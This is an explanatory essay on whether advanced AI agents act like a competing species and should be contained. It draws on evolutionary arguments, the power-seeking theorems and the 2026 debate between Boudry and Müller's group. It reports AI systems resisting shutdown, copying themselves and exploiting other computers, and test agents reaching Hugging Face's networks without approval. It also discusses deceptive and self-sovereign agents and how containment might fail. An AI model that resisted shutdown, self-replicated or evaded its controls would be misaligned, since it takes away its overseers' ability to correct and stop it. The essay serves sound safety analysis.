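# AI agents as a competing species, and the case for containing them

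## The argument and its terms

Several AI researchers, executives and policy writers compare advanced AI agents to a new species. An AI agent is an AI model that someone has connected to tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, and left to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. The comparison implies that agents will multiply and compete with people for energy, computing power, money and influence. Some writers conclude that people should contain agents soon, with technical barriers and laws, before agents can keep themselves running without human help.

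Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, summarised the argument in a BBC interview on 17 September 2026. He said that companies that keep developing systems able to create their own objectives, earn money and own assets are "seeding a new silicon species which will no doubt compete with us for resources" (Eastern Eye, *AI Could Become a 'New Silicon Species', Says Mustafa Suleyman*). He expects this competition no matter how much such systems claim to value humanity, according to NDTV Profit's *'Everybody Must Be Aligned'*.

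David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, wrote in the Guardian on 6 March 2026 that AI is "en route to artificial life" and that tomorrow's agents "could supplant us". QOSHE's *AI agents could pose a risk to humanity* (2026) reproduces the article. Krueger and Suleyman agree on the threat but differ on the remedy, which is one reason to examine each part of the argument before judging the whole.

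### Agents, weights, compute, containment, alignment

Definitions of an agent differ mainly in how much independence they require. In *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, Toner, Bansemer and colleagues use the word for AI systems that actively pursue goals. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, considers a model more "agentic" the more capable it is of acting autonomously.

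In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes an autonomous entity as one that sets its own goals and tries to achieve them, though he allows that these may be subgoals of a goal that a person supplied. For example, an agent asked to run an online shop cannot do so if its server is shut off, so keeping the server paid for and running becomes one of its goals, even though no one chose that goal.

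A trained model consists of weights, the enormous set of numbers that training adjusts. Training or running a model takes computing power, called compute, which requires hardware, electricity and money. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, considers the cost of running a model the only thing intrinsic to AI that keeps agents from copying themselves without limit.

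Ball illustrates the difference between weights and access with a case from July 2026. Agents that OpenAI was testing internally got onto the internet and into the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without human approval. The agents' weights stayed on OpenAI's machines throughout, so as a last resort someone could have found the hardware and cut the power.

A self-sovereign agent is one that no person controls. It pays for its own computing and moves it between systems, so no one can stop it by shutting down a single system. Ball takes the term from the AI safety researcher Dawn Song. She and her co-authors list four characteristics of such an agent: it decides for itself what to do, obtains and pays for compute, can move its weights and software between infrastructure providers, and changes its behaviour and makes new tools as conditions change.

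"Rogue" and "self-sovereign" have different meanings. Ball calls agents rogue if they act without human knowledge or approval, while Bengio calls a system potentially rogue only if it could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity. The Hugging Face agents were rogue in Ball's sense but not self-sovereign, and he thinks some self-sovereign agents may turn out to be productive and lawful.

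Even Ball's milder use of "rogue" has critics. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that the agents did exactly what they had been trained to do and that the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, blames negligence. If they are right, the incident is poor evidence that agents develop their own agendas. It is still evidence about how well barriers hold, since this one failed against agents that were only pursuing their task.

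Containment means limiting what an agent can access, copy, spend or do. These limits should hold whatever the agent's goals are. Technical containment builds them into software, networks and hardware, for example through a spending cap that the agent cannot raise. Institutional containment uses laws, duties and organisations to restrict where agents run, determine who is responsible for them and provide ways to stop them.

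Alignment is the attempt to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend. A developer who trusted an agent's alignment completely would have little use for the spending cap, which is there in case the developer has misjudged the agent.

### From Butler to the "silicon species"

The comparison of machines to a competing species appeared in print less than four years after *On the Origin of Species*. In June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler titled "Darwin among the Machines". Butler treated machines as a kind of mechanical life that was developing much faster than animals ever had, and he thought that people were breeding their own successors by improving them. Humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He called for the immediate destruction of every machine,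 though it is hard to say how seriously he meant it.

Butler reworked the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a society has got rid of its machines. Alan Turing cited the novel in a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". He said that once machines could think, they would probably soon surpass people, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. His argument relied on machines becoming more intelligent than their makers, and did not require breeding or selection.

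The AI researcher Richard Ngo made this line of thought into an explicit argument in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) and called it the second species argument. The argument is that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that their goals will conflict with human ones, and that the AIs will therefore gain control of humanity's future. Ngo uses "species" to describe a relation of power like the one humans have over other animals. The argument does not require AI systems to reproduce or evolve.

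In the TED talk *What is an AI anyway?*, Suleyman (2024) offered "a new digital species" as a metaphor for what AI companies were making. Two years later he used almost the same phrase as a warning.

Biology returned to the discussion in 2026. A paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* discussed "evolvable AI", systems that could evolve in the literal sense. After the Hugging Face incident, Perrigo's TIME article *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (2026) used the ecology of invasions to explain what an escape might mean. This comparison is narrower than Butler's. An invasive species does damage because the place it enters has no defences against it, and it need not be cleverer than anything already living there.

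### The five premises

Put in order, the argument for containment runs as follows.

1. Agents can persist, copy themselves and change, as living populations do.
2. They will seek resources that people need.
3. The more capable competitor displaces the other.
4. Nobody can make the agents' goals reliable in time.
5. People can put containment in place quickly, and it will hold well enough.

Therefore people should contain agents now.

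Under the first premise, a fault in one AI system can become a problem with a population of them. Krueger bases this premise on experiments in which AI systems tried to avoid shutdown or modification, in some cases by attempting to copy themselves. He concludes that AI is getting closer to being able to "survive and reproduce autonomously". The experiments don't establish whether a copy could find and pay for somewhere to run, which it would need to do to persist.

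Two separate arguments support the second premise. The first is about selection. If agents copy themselves with variation, the lineages that gather more compute and money will leave more copies, and eventually most agents will be ones that gather resources. The second is about subgoals. Ball argues that any sufficiently capable agent with a long-range objective may find it rational to protect its access to compute, money, credentials and copies of itself, because losing them would frustrate the objective. He adds that this requires no consciousness or sentience. The general claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means is called instrumental convergence.

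Only the reasoning from selection depends on the first premise, so a critic who shows that agents do not evolve has not shown that they will leave people's resources alone.

Bengio's claim about competition is more cautious than the third premise. He writes that major harm *may* follow if humans compete with a superintelligent AI for resources or power, or get in the way of its goals, and he grants that "may" is not "will". Displacement is a stronger claim than harm, and it needs a separate argument about which resources are scarce and whether humans and AI need them in the same way.

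The writers support the fourth premise on several independent grounds. Bengio points out that nobody yet knows how to align such systems well enough, and that a large difference in power could magnify a slight misalignment. Krueger (2026) adds in *Rogue AI is already here* that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Ball argues that even if researchers found a good alignment method, not every AI company on Earth would be bound to use it, so badly aligned agents would exist alongside well-aligned ones.

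Ball's point weakens the fifth premise as much as it weakens alignment, because a method of containment would not bind every company either. The fifth premise is also in tension with the third. As agents become more capable, it becomes more plausible that they would displace people and less plausible that a barrier designed by humans would hold them. The argument therefore requires a period in which agents are already dangerous enough to justify containment but still weak enough for it to work. This is why its proponents insist on acting quickly. Someone who thinks this period has not begun, or is already over, can accept the first four premises and reject the conclusion.

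The conclusion also depends on a judgement, missing from the five premises, that containment is worth its drawbacks. Companies and individuals want agents that can browse, buy and act unsupervised, and every limit makes the agents less useful.

### Accepting some premises without the others

Ball and Joshua Joseph, the chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, both use the species comparison, but neither concludes that agents should be contained. Ball calls the arrival of self-sovereign agents inevitable, and his best analogy for it is the introduction of a new species into an ecosystem. Ecosystems contain predators and parasites, but also trees, which produce oxygen that people breathe without paying for it. Ball thinks that agents working to cover their own costs might benefit people in a similar way. He thinks that which strategy prevails depends on human institutions, and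 he proposes one such institution, a system of persistent identities for agents. He argues that a complete ban would shut agents out of lawful work and push them towards crime. He would fight the rogue agents and seek a kind of symbiosis with the rest. Of the argument's premises, Ball accepts most of the first, second and fourth, doubts that competition must end in displacement, and rejects the fifth.

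In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joseph says that independent agents are "something like a new species" and that people will have to coexist with them. He and his colleagues use the domestication of animals to teach the subject, but warn that the analogy has limits. People picture harm from an animal as a single violent act, but harm from agents may come more from a swarm of low-risk systems that do damage only collectively and over time.

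Joseph has practical doubts about control. To shut down a rogue agent, someone would have to trace a harmful act to it, find the person responsible and the hardware it runs on, and be able to force that hardware off. Any of these steps could fail if the agent ran in a country beyond the reach of American law or on many hijacked machines at once. Joseph therefore asks what people could offer agents in exchange for good conduct, such as a form of legal personhood.

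Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) draw on evolution more hopefully in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for Google DeepMind's institute. Their model is the major transitions in the history of life, such as the move to multicellular organisms, which they describe as highly social. They expect advanced AI to arrive as societies of agents that people must learn to orchestrate, govern and live among.

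Krueger fully accepts the danger but doubts that containing agents one by one will work. In the Guardian article, he notes that software for turning a chatbot into an agent is freely available, as are many powerful models, so it will be hard to stop people from handing over control. He wants enforceable international limits on AI capabilities and development instead. Three weeks later, in *Rogue AI is already here*, he called for a global shutdown of advanced AI development, which governments could achieve by controlling or eliminating the advanced chips it depends on.

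The competition premise does not require agents to escape or rebel. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, computer scientist David Duvenaud warns that AI could quietly outcompete people in every part of society while laboratories concentrate on preventing rogue takeovers. Containing each agent would do little to prevent this, because the agents would be where their owners had put them.

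Suleyman argues for containment without appealing to evolution. In *¿Tiene Claude derechos?*, the Spanish version of an essay for Project Syndicate, he describes AI agents as systems with no innate preferences that exist to follow instructions and meet goals set by humans. In his view, they would become a "species" because of decisions companies make. One such decision is to give systems their own objectives, income and property. Another, which he attributes to the AI company Anthropic, is to train a model to regard itself as possibly conscious and deserving of rights. He argues that granting such rights would make both alignment and containment much harder.

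Ball never relies on the first premise, so evidence that agents do not evolve would not refute his case. But this also creates a weakness, because if the danger comes from design decisions, every capable developer has to refrain from making them. Ball reports having met people, some of them well funded, who say they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents.

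## Whether AI agents evolve as a species does

The first premise is that agents can persist, copy themselves and change as living populations do. AI agents are not a species under the biological species concept, which the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr set out in 1942. It defines a species as a group of populations whose members can interbreed with one another but not with members of other such groups. AI models do not mate, although engineers can merge two models by averaging their weights, which is a little like breeding. This usually works only if both models descend from the same parent model. Developers also routinely copy useful features between unrelated models, which is rarely possible between separate animal species.

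A population can evolve without fitting the biological species concept. Bacteria do not fit it because they reproduce by dividing, yet they evolve resistance to antibiotics. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that natural selection depends neither on DNA nor on the concept of a species. Some writers stretch the word, as Sherwin (2024) does in *Pan-Evo* by using "species" for separate groups of information, living or not. The useful question for the premise is whether AI systems undergo natural selection and, if so, what kind.

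### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin stated three conditions for natural selection. Individuals in a population must differ (variation). Offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that affect survival and reproduction (inheritance). Some variants must leave more offspring than others (differential fitness). If a population meets all three conditions, the traits that lead to more offspring become more common.

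An AI agent has several parts that people or programs can copy separately, so each part needs its own check.

| Part | Variation | Inheritance | Differences in reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developers train different models; users adjust and merge them | A copy is exact, and an adjusted model keeps most of what its parent learned | People download and build on some models far more than others |
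| Agent software (the code that connects a model to its tools) | Programmers rewrite it, and so do some agents | A new version keeps much of the old code | Developers adopt some designs and drop others |
| Prompts (written instructions to the model) | People and automated searches reword them | A copy of a text is exact | Users keep the prompts that work |
| Running copies | Copies of one model start out the same, then differ in their instructions and saved memory | A new copy has only what its predecessor saved and passed on | Operators start more copies of agents that do useful work |

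Weights, software and prompts easily meet the conditions for evolution. Running copies are the doubtful case because many stop when their task is finished and leave nothing behind, yet they are what most people imagine when they hear about a species of agents.

Newer systems save more of an agent's changes. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) describes one, Continual Harness, in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during a single long run. If new copies started from those saved changes, running agents would meet the inheritance condition as well.

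AI systems also differ from organisms in where their variation comes from. Cells copy DNA with very few errors, at most about one per ten billion base pairs in each generation, but those errors supply much of the variation that evolution needs. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so AI systems vary only if a programmer, an automated search or the agent itself edits them. Boudry and Friederich regard most computer viruses as a marginal case of evolution because the viruses multiply without changing.

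Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, requires very little of inheritance. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, counts any resemblance between one generation of AI and the next. By this standard even a model that developers train from scratch inherits something, because they reuse earlier designs and data. He bases this on the Price equation, a general description of how a trait changes in a population:

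w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z measures the trait (say, how deceptive an agent is), w is the number of descendants an individual leaves, and Δz̄ is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. The covariance measures how strongly having more of the trait goes with leaving more descendants. The last term, an average over the population, accounts for descendants that differ from their parents.

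The equation includes the covariance between the trait and the number of descendants, but not its cause. A breeder who keeps the friendliest puppies produces a covariance, and so does a winter that kills the wolves with the thinnest coats. Much of the dispute about AI evolution concerns this difference between selection by people and selection by the environment.

### From competition to selfish agents

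Hendrycks's argument begins with competition among developers and users. He expects many different agents, because companies, armies and individuals want different things and will adapt models to suit themselves. In his scenario, companies delegate work to agents because agents cost less than employees. People check the results at first, but stop after months without needing to correct anything, because checking costs money. Companies then give the agents vaguer goals, along with bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. A company that refuses loses business to its rivals.

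Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also take profitable illegal actions, so it will tend to earn more even if it rarely takes them. Other companies copy the more profitable design, and the looser rule spreads by selection.

Hendrycks expects the same to happen with agents that deceive people, accumulate influence or are hard to switch off. For example, a company cutting costs can easily drop an agent that writes its newsletter, but not one that runs its payroll and supply chain. The second agent therefore lasts longer, whether or not anyone designed it to.

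Hendrycks argues that once agents design their successors, human intentions will matter less and less, and many generations could pass within minutes. He concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish. Some developers may build altruistic agents, but he expects these to lose to the selfish ones. He allows that unprecedented global coordination could stop this process by preventing the competition.

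In this argument, "selfish" describes behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, intentionally or not. Hendrycks says that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish in this sense. The power loom would also qualify, since its design spread while hand weavers lost their work. It takes a further argument to show that agents that are selfish in this sense will work against people.

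His evidence that competition already erodes safety comes from the history of AI. Engineers could inspect the rules that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, followed when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Twenty years later AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and language models have since acquired abilities that their developers did not foresee. These examples show that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that the systems became more selfish.

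In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart for evidence of the opposite trend: newer models score better on alignment tests, and competition encourages companies to improve them. Krueger's point that current tests can show danger but not safety applies to those scores too.

### Who controls the copying

A simple calculation shows how much depends on who removes copies. Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent are running, and 100 of them are a variant that copies itself 1.2 times as fast as the rest. In each round, the ordinary copies replace themselves, while each copy of the variant leaves 1.2 copies on average. After *n* rounds, the ratio of variant to ordinary copies is 1.2ⁿ/99. The variant becomes the majority once 1.2ⁿ exceeds 99, which takes 26 rounds. By then there are about 11,400 copies of the variant and still 9,900 ordinary copies.

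Now suppose people delete half of the variant's copies in each round. Its rate falls to 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, so 100 copies become 60, then 36. After ten rounds fewer than one is left on average, and the variant eventually dies out.

The variant shrinks if people delete more than one in six of its copies, so they would not need to delete half. If they delete only one in ten, its rate is 1.08 and it still passes half the population, though this takes 60 rounds. People also have to recognise the variant. If they delete half of all copies without telling the two kinds apart, both decline, but the variant keeps its advantage and still becomes the majority.

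The question is who deletes AI agents, and whether they can tell which ones to delete. Boudry and Friederich base their main distinction on the same question. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Animals that escape and breed on their own go feral. House cats, most of which choose their own mates, are one intermediate case.

Dogs varied, inherited traits and left different numbers of offspring, so they met all of Lewontin's conditions, but they still became less selfish. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds became meek and obedient.

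Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's minimal definition to show that AI systems evolve, but his conclusion about selfishness relies on blind selection, in which no one chooses. This is a fair objection to inferring selfishness from Lewontin's definition alone. It does not fully answer Hendrycks, because in his account people do the choosing much of the time, and competition makes them choose badly.

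Boudry and Friederich answer that point with the history of other technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, Pan Am's security failures and the resulting legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would lower its safety standards.

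The comparison with airlines is weaker for agents that harm people other than their users. A passenger on an unsafe plane shares the danger, but a company whose agent deceives its competitors' customers may profit. Regulation and liability would have to supply the pressure that passengers supply in aviation. Boudry and Friederich admit that this will be harder for AI because its uses are varied and its inner workings obscure, but they see no reason why either difficulty would favour selfish systems.

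Today's AI systems are domesticated if the test is who controls their reproduction, because people decide which models to train, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. The Hugging Face agents were domesticated in this sense too, since their weights never left OpenAI's machines. But Boudry and Friederich insist that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", and give the example of an army that breeds AI systems to be as lethal as possible.

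Control is one of several respects in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith places populations in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions include how accurately individuals copy themselves and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Typical animal populations lie near one corner of this space, where traits pass from parents to offspring and change in small steps. Boudry and Friederich place AI farther from that corner because engineers make large planned changes and borrow improvements from one another's systems.

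In the earlier example, if the developers of the ordinary agents copy the variant's advantage after ten rounds, the variant's share stops growing at about 6%. Every agent then has the feature that made the variant spread, but no lineage has taken over. However, bacteria also pass genes to one another, including genes for antibiotic resistance, so borrowing can spread a harmful trait faster than descent alone.

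Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for feral AI. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money over many generations, selfish and dominant systems would probably emerge. They add that highly intelligent agents might design their own successors instead of leaving this to blind selection. That would make the process less Darwinian, but not necessarily better for people.

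*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* sets a stricter condition. It argues that computers could evolve into humanity's successors only if they learned to replicate themselves completely, without human help, and kept getting better at it. If "completely" includes making chips, this is a long way off. But an agent could spread outside human control without building computers, by using machines people had already built, much as a virus reproduces in cells it did not make.

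### The breeder and ecosystem scenarios

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think feral evolution is closer than Boudry and Friederich do. In "Evolvable AI: Threats of a New Major Transition in Evolution", published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 20 April 2026, they suggest that evolvable AI could cause a change comparable to the major transitions in the history of life. There have been only seven or eight of these transitions in nearly four billion years, according to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026).

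They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people decide which AI systems to copy and keep, from an ecosystem scenario, in which people no longer decide and the systems that spread are the ones that manage to copy themselves and survive. These correspond closely to Boudry and Friederich's domestication and ferality.

Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated ecosystem in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. No one scored the programs or picked the winners. Over many generations, parasites appeared in such simulations, and then parasites of the parasites, though the programs were far too simple to plan anything. Tierra shows that selection without a breeder can produce exploitation in software, but it ran inside a sealed environment whose rules made copying easy.

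The Darwin Gödel Machine, a current AI research system, keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests that version on programming problems. Some of the changes make the agents better at changing themselves. Müller and his co-authors think techniques like this are moving gradually closer to the ecosystem scenario.

Boudry disagrees because people chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents produce successors. He is right that this is breeding. But the system already makes and tests the variants itself, so people mainly just choose the test. Suppose a developer replaced the test with a bank balance and let each agent spend its earnings on more copies. If the agents could earn enough to pay for those copies, people would no longer be selecting which agents reproduce.

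Müller and his co-authors also doubt that selective breeding will keep AI under control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that farmers bred animals and plants for traits, such as milk yield, that did not affect people's ability to control their reproduction. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or escape.

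Boudry replies that chess computers have far surpassed human players without becoming any harder to control. The comparison is not very convincing, because a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an agent that is good at programming and planning could use those skills against the barriers around it. Boudry's underlying point, that ability does not by itself create a desire to escape, is stronger. The separate argument from instrumental convergence addresses whether such a desire could arise without evolution. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), another version of Boudry's essay, says that argument rests on contested assumptions.

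Müller and his co-authors think AI could become dangerous without exceeding human intelligence. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates mammals without any intelligence. They also expect AI to evolve faster than organisms, because agents could pass on what they had learned and design improvements instead of waiting for useful mutations.

They mainly recommend that people keep complete central control over the reproduction of AI systems, since partial control would favour whatever escapes it. The paper's abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, also proposes treating model variants as genetic material and changing selection pressures so that deceptive systems do worse. Complete central control is already impossible for models whose weights anyone can download, but it could still apply to future models and to the large data centres that run them.

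### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his essay into a letter to PNAS, which published it with a short reply. He then continued the argument online in *What Does AI Want?*. Both sides regard uncontrolled AI evolution as dangerous but disagree, mainly about how close it is.

In their original paper, Müller and his co-authors objected that Boudry and Friederich assume central control over copying. When weights are public, thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors choose which variants to keep. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for engagement, and a criminal for skill at attacking computers.

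Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Medieval farmers produced crop varieties without any central plan, and no one would call that blind selection. He adds that people with different aims will breed AI in different directions, which makes it less likely that one selfish type will take over.

This answers the claim that open models are already evolving like wild populations. It is much weaker evidence that they are safe, as Boudry recognises when he compares harmful AI products to cigarettes. Some traits may also spread almost regardless of who selects the models, since a variant that is hard to remove will last longer on any computer, whether it belongs to a hobbyist or a criminal.

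In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding AI systems can go wrong even under human control. As the systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, if a failure happens on average once in 100,000 runs, 10,000 test runs have about a 90% chance of missing it.

Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged by appearances for thousands of years, with no knowledge of genes. But a breeder's misjudgment affected one dog or at worst a litter, while a company that misjudges a model may run a million copies with the same fault.

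Müller and his co-authors say that AI systems already show deceptive abilities, making it harder to tell which systems are safe. Boudry thinks this confuses real deception with its appearance. A moth whose wings imitate another animal does not intend anything, but its genes spread if the imitation works. A language model's survival does not depend in this way on fooling users. It produces deceptive text because it learned from human writing, and developers who notice the deception train the next version to avoid it.

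Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives an AI system leverage over people, however the deception arose. A system could use that leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate with variation. Boudry's distinction matters for deciding whether deception evolved but makes little difference to a tester judging whether a system is safe. Retraining removes only the deception that developers detect, so it could leave behind the kinds they miss.

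Boudry and Friederich have a better argument against the Darwinian worry that natural selection will make AI agents selfish. An agent might hide its selfishness from the developers who breed it, but only if it is already selfish. For natural selection to explain that selfishness, agents would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations, with developers failing to select against the trait each time. No one has shown that this is happening.

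Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, sometimes by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve, but argue that the abilities make a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. Their original paper asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment".

Boudry objects that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, while people have always controlled AI's reproduction. The reply is that he misread the comparison, which was about the failure to regulate known dangers before the pandemic. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the ways such a disease could emerge.

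His objection counts against the sudden appearance of highly evolved AI parasites, but less against a designed agent that can already copy itself. Such an agent would not need a long evolutionary history to start spreading, and could begin to evolve after it escaped.

Müller and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle, which Boudry considers biased against new technology. They disagree less in practice than this suggests, because Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He even considers it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or through malice.

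But he rejects the claim that this would probably be a catastrophe. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with domesticated AIs hunting the feral ones. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, though he admits that humans drove many large animals to extinction. Those animals, he replies, had no technology and no intelligent allies, whereas humans would have well-behaved AIs to help them against feral ones.

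### Recognising a lineage

Neither side says exactly when a bred system becomes a wild one. Shweta Rana and Harpreet Singh, in a letter to PNAS on 10 July 2026, propose that regulators look for a working evolutionary loop in the whole agent system, including its software and memory. They would assess five properties:

- whether the system can replicate or start new instances on its own;
- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or other changes persist and pass to later versions;
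- whether it can produce variation, for example by rewriting or retraining itself;
- whether anything selects among the variants, such as rewards, sales or success at evading controls;
- whether it has access to browsers, cloud computing, robots or similar resources.

A modern coding assistant may already have most of these properties. It can save notes, write new tools and use the internet, and its developers keep the versions that sell. The first property, starting new copies without permission, matters most because a system that has it no longer depends on a breeder to reproduce. Rana and Singh would therefore forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own or deploying themselves without supervision. They would also require agent variants to be signed and revocable, and shutdown to be tested under unfamiliar conditions.

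These are mostly prohibitions. The letter gives no number for how much persistence or variation is too much, so regulators would still have to decide when an ordinary product counts as an evolving population.

Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, which would show where each variant's prompts, memory, tools and model changes came from. In the earlier example, such records would help people recognise the faster-copying variant and delete only that one. A company can keep these records for the agents it runs itself, but not for copies that strangers have downloaded and altered.

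## Competition for resources and when it leads to displacement

The argument's second premise is that agents will seek resources that people need, and its third is that the more capable competitor displaces the other. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. It would apply even to a single agent that never copied itself.

### Why an agent might gather resources

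The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) illustrated the claim with a chess-playing robot. He argued that without special precautions it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources at other people's expense. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he explained that the robot would need computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and tutors. Copies in several places would protect it, because losing any one would matter less.

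The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Some intermediate goals make an agent more likely to achieve many different final goals in many situations, so he expects many intelligent agents to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

Even an agent with a small goal could gather a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines one that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check that there are 32, and then check again. It has no reason to stop unless checking has some drawback for it or it finds a better use for the resources.

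Bostrom's strongest conclusions concern a superintelligent agent without serious rivals. He grants that an agent may not find it worthwhile to gather resources if it competes with others of similar power, or if it lacks the technology to do so without much effort or expense. Agents that have to pay for electricity and deal with companies, courts and one another are closer to these cases. They would still have a reason to gather resources, but only until the effort and expense of getting more outweighed the benefit.

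*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes one item on Bostrom's list, goal preservation. It argues that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, and so has not neglected the means to any goal it still has. If this is right, goal preservation comes off the list, but acquiring resources stays on it. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) mentions a broader objection, that agents with different goals may just as naturally choose different means as the same ones.

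Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many agents will therefore pursue power.
- They will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future.

Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that the usual defences of instrumental convergence do not establish the third claim, which the argument for an AI catastrophe needs.

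The premise that AI agents would compete with people for resources does not require any agent to seek to disempower anyone. A large number of agents could push up the price of electricity just by using it, much as drivers cause traffic jams without wanting to block the road.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replaced the informal argument with a mathematical one. They model the world as a set of states, with actions that move an agent from one state to another and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward. They define the power of a state *s* as follows:

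POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V\* is the most reward the agent can collect from there onwards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is an average over many reward functions, each standing for a possible goal. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing just because the future is long.

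Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is shut down can never leave its state, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which is one final state, or stay on and choose among three others, and its reward depends only on the final state. Of all the ways to assign four different rewards to the four states, a quarter give shutdown the highest reward, so staying on is optimal in the other three quarters. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, staying on is optimal in 99% of the assignments. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for environments with certain symmetries, which many environments with an off switch have.

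The theorem is based on a count of possible goals, but developers do not choose goals at random. It also assumes that the agent always finds the best policy, which no trained system does. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when real AI systems might start to seek power on a large scale.

Gaining more power is not always optimal, even in the model. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes a choice between an action that leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and one that leads to a state with a power of only 2/3. The action that gains less power has a two-thirds chance of being optimal. An agent can sometimes reach its goal more directly without seeking power, just as someone who wants bread doesn't need to travel to a big railway station when the bakery is next door.

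Turner later dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) covers any agent whose choices someone can redirect by changing its goal. For example, an agent might have a dial that sets its goal, with six settings. If it accepts shutdown at setting 1 and stays on at the other five, most settings keep it running, even if it isn't good at anything. An agent that accepted shutdown at every setting would not be redirectable in this way, so the theorem would not apply to it.

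The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an agent that accepts shutdown whatever its task, if someone succeeds in building one. Turner draws a similar conclusion on his website, TurnTrout. The world determines which plans can succeed, but an agent's choice depends on how it generates and compares plans. Suppose a dangerous plan has a 95% chance of success and the best safe plan has 90%. An agent that considers only the chance of success picks the dangerous plan, while one with a reliable safety constraint picks the safe plan despite its lower chance. Turner adds that he is not arguing that advanced AI will be safe.

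### Chess programs and open-ended tasks

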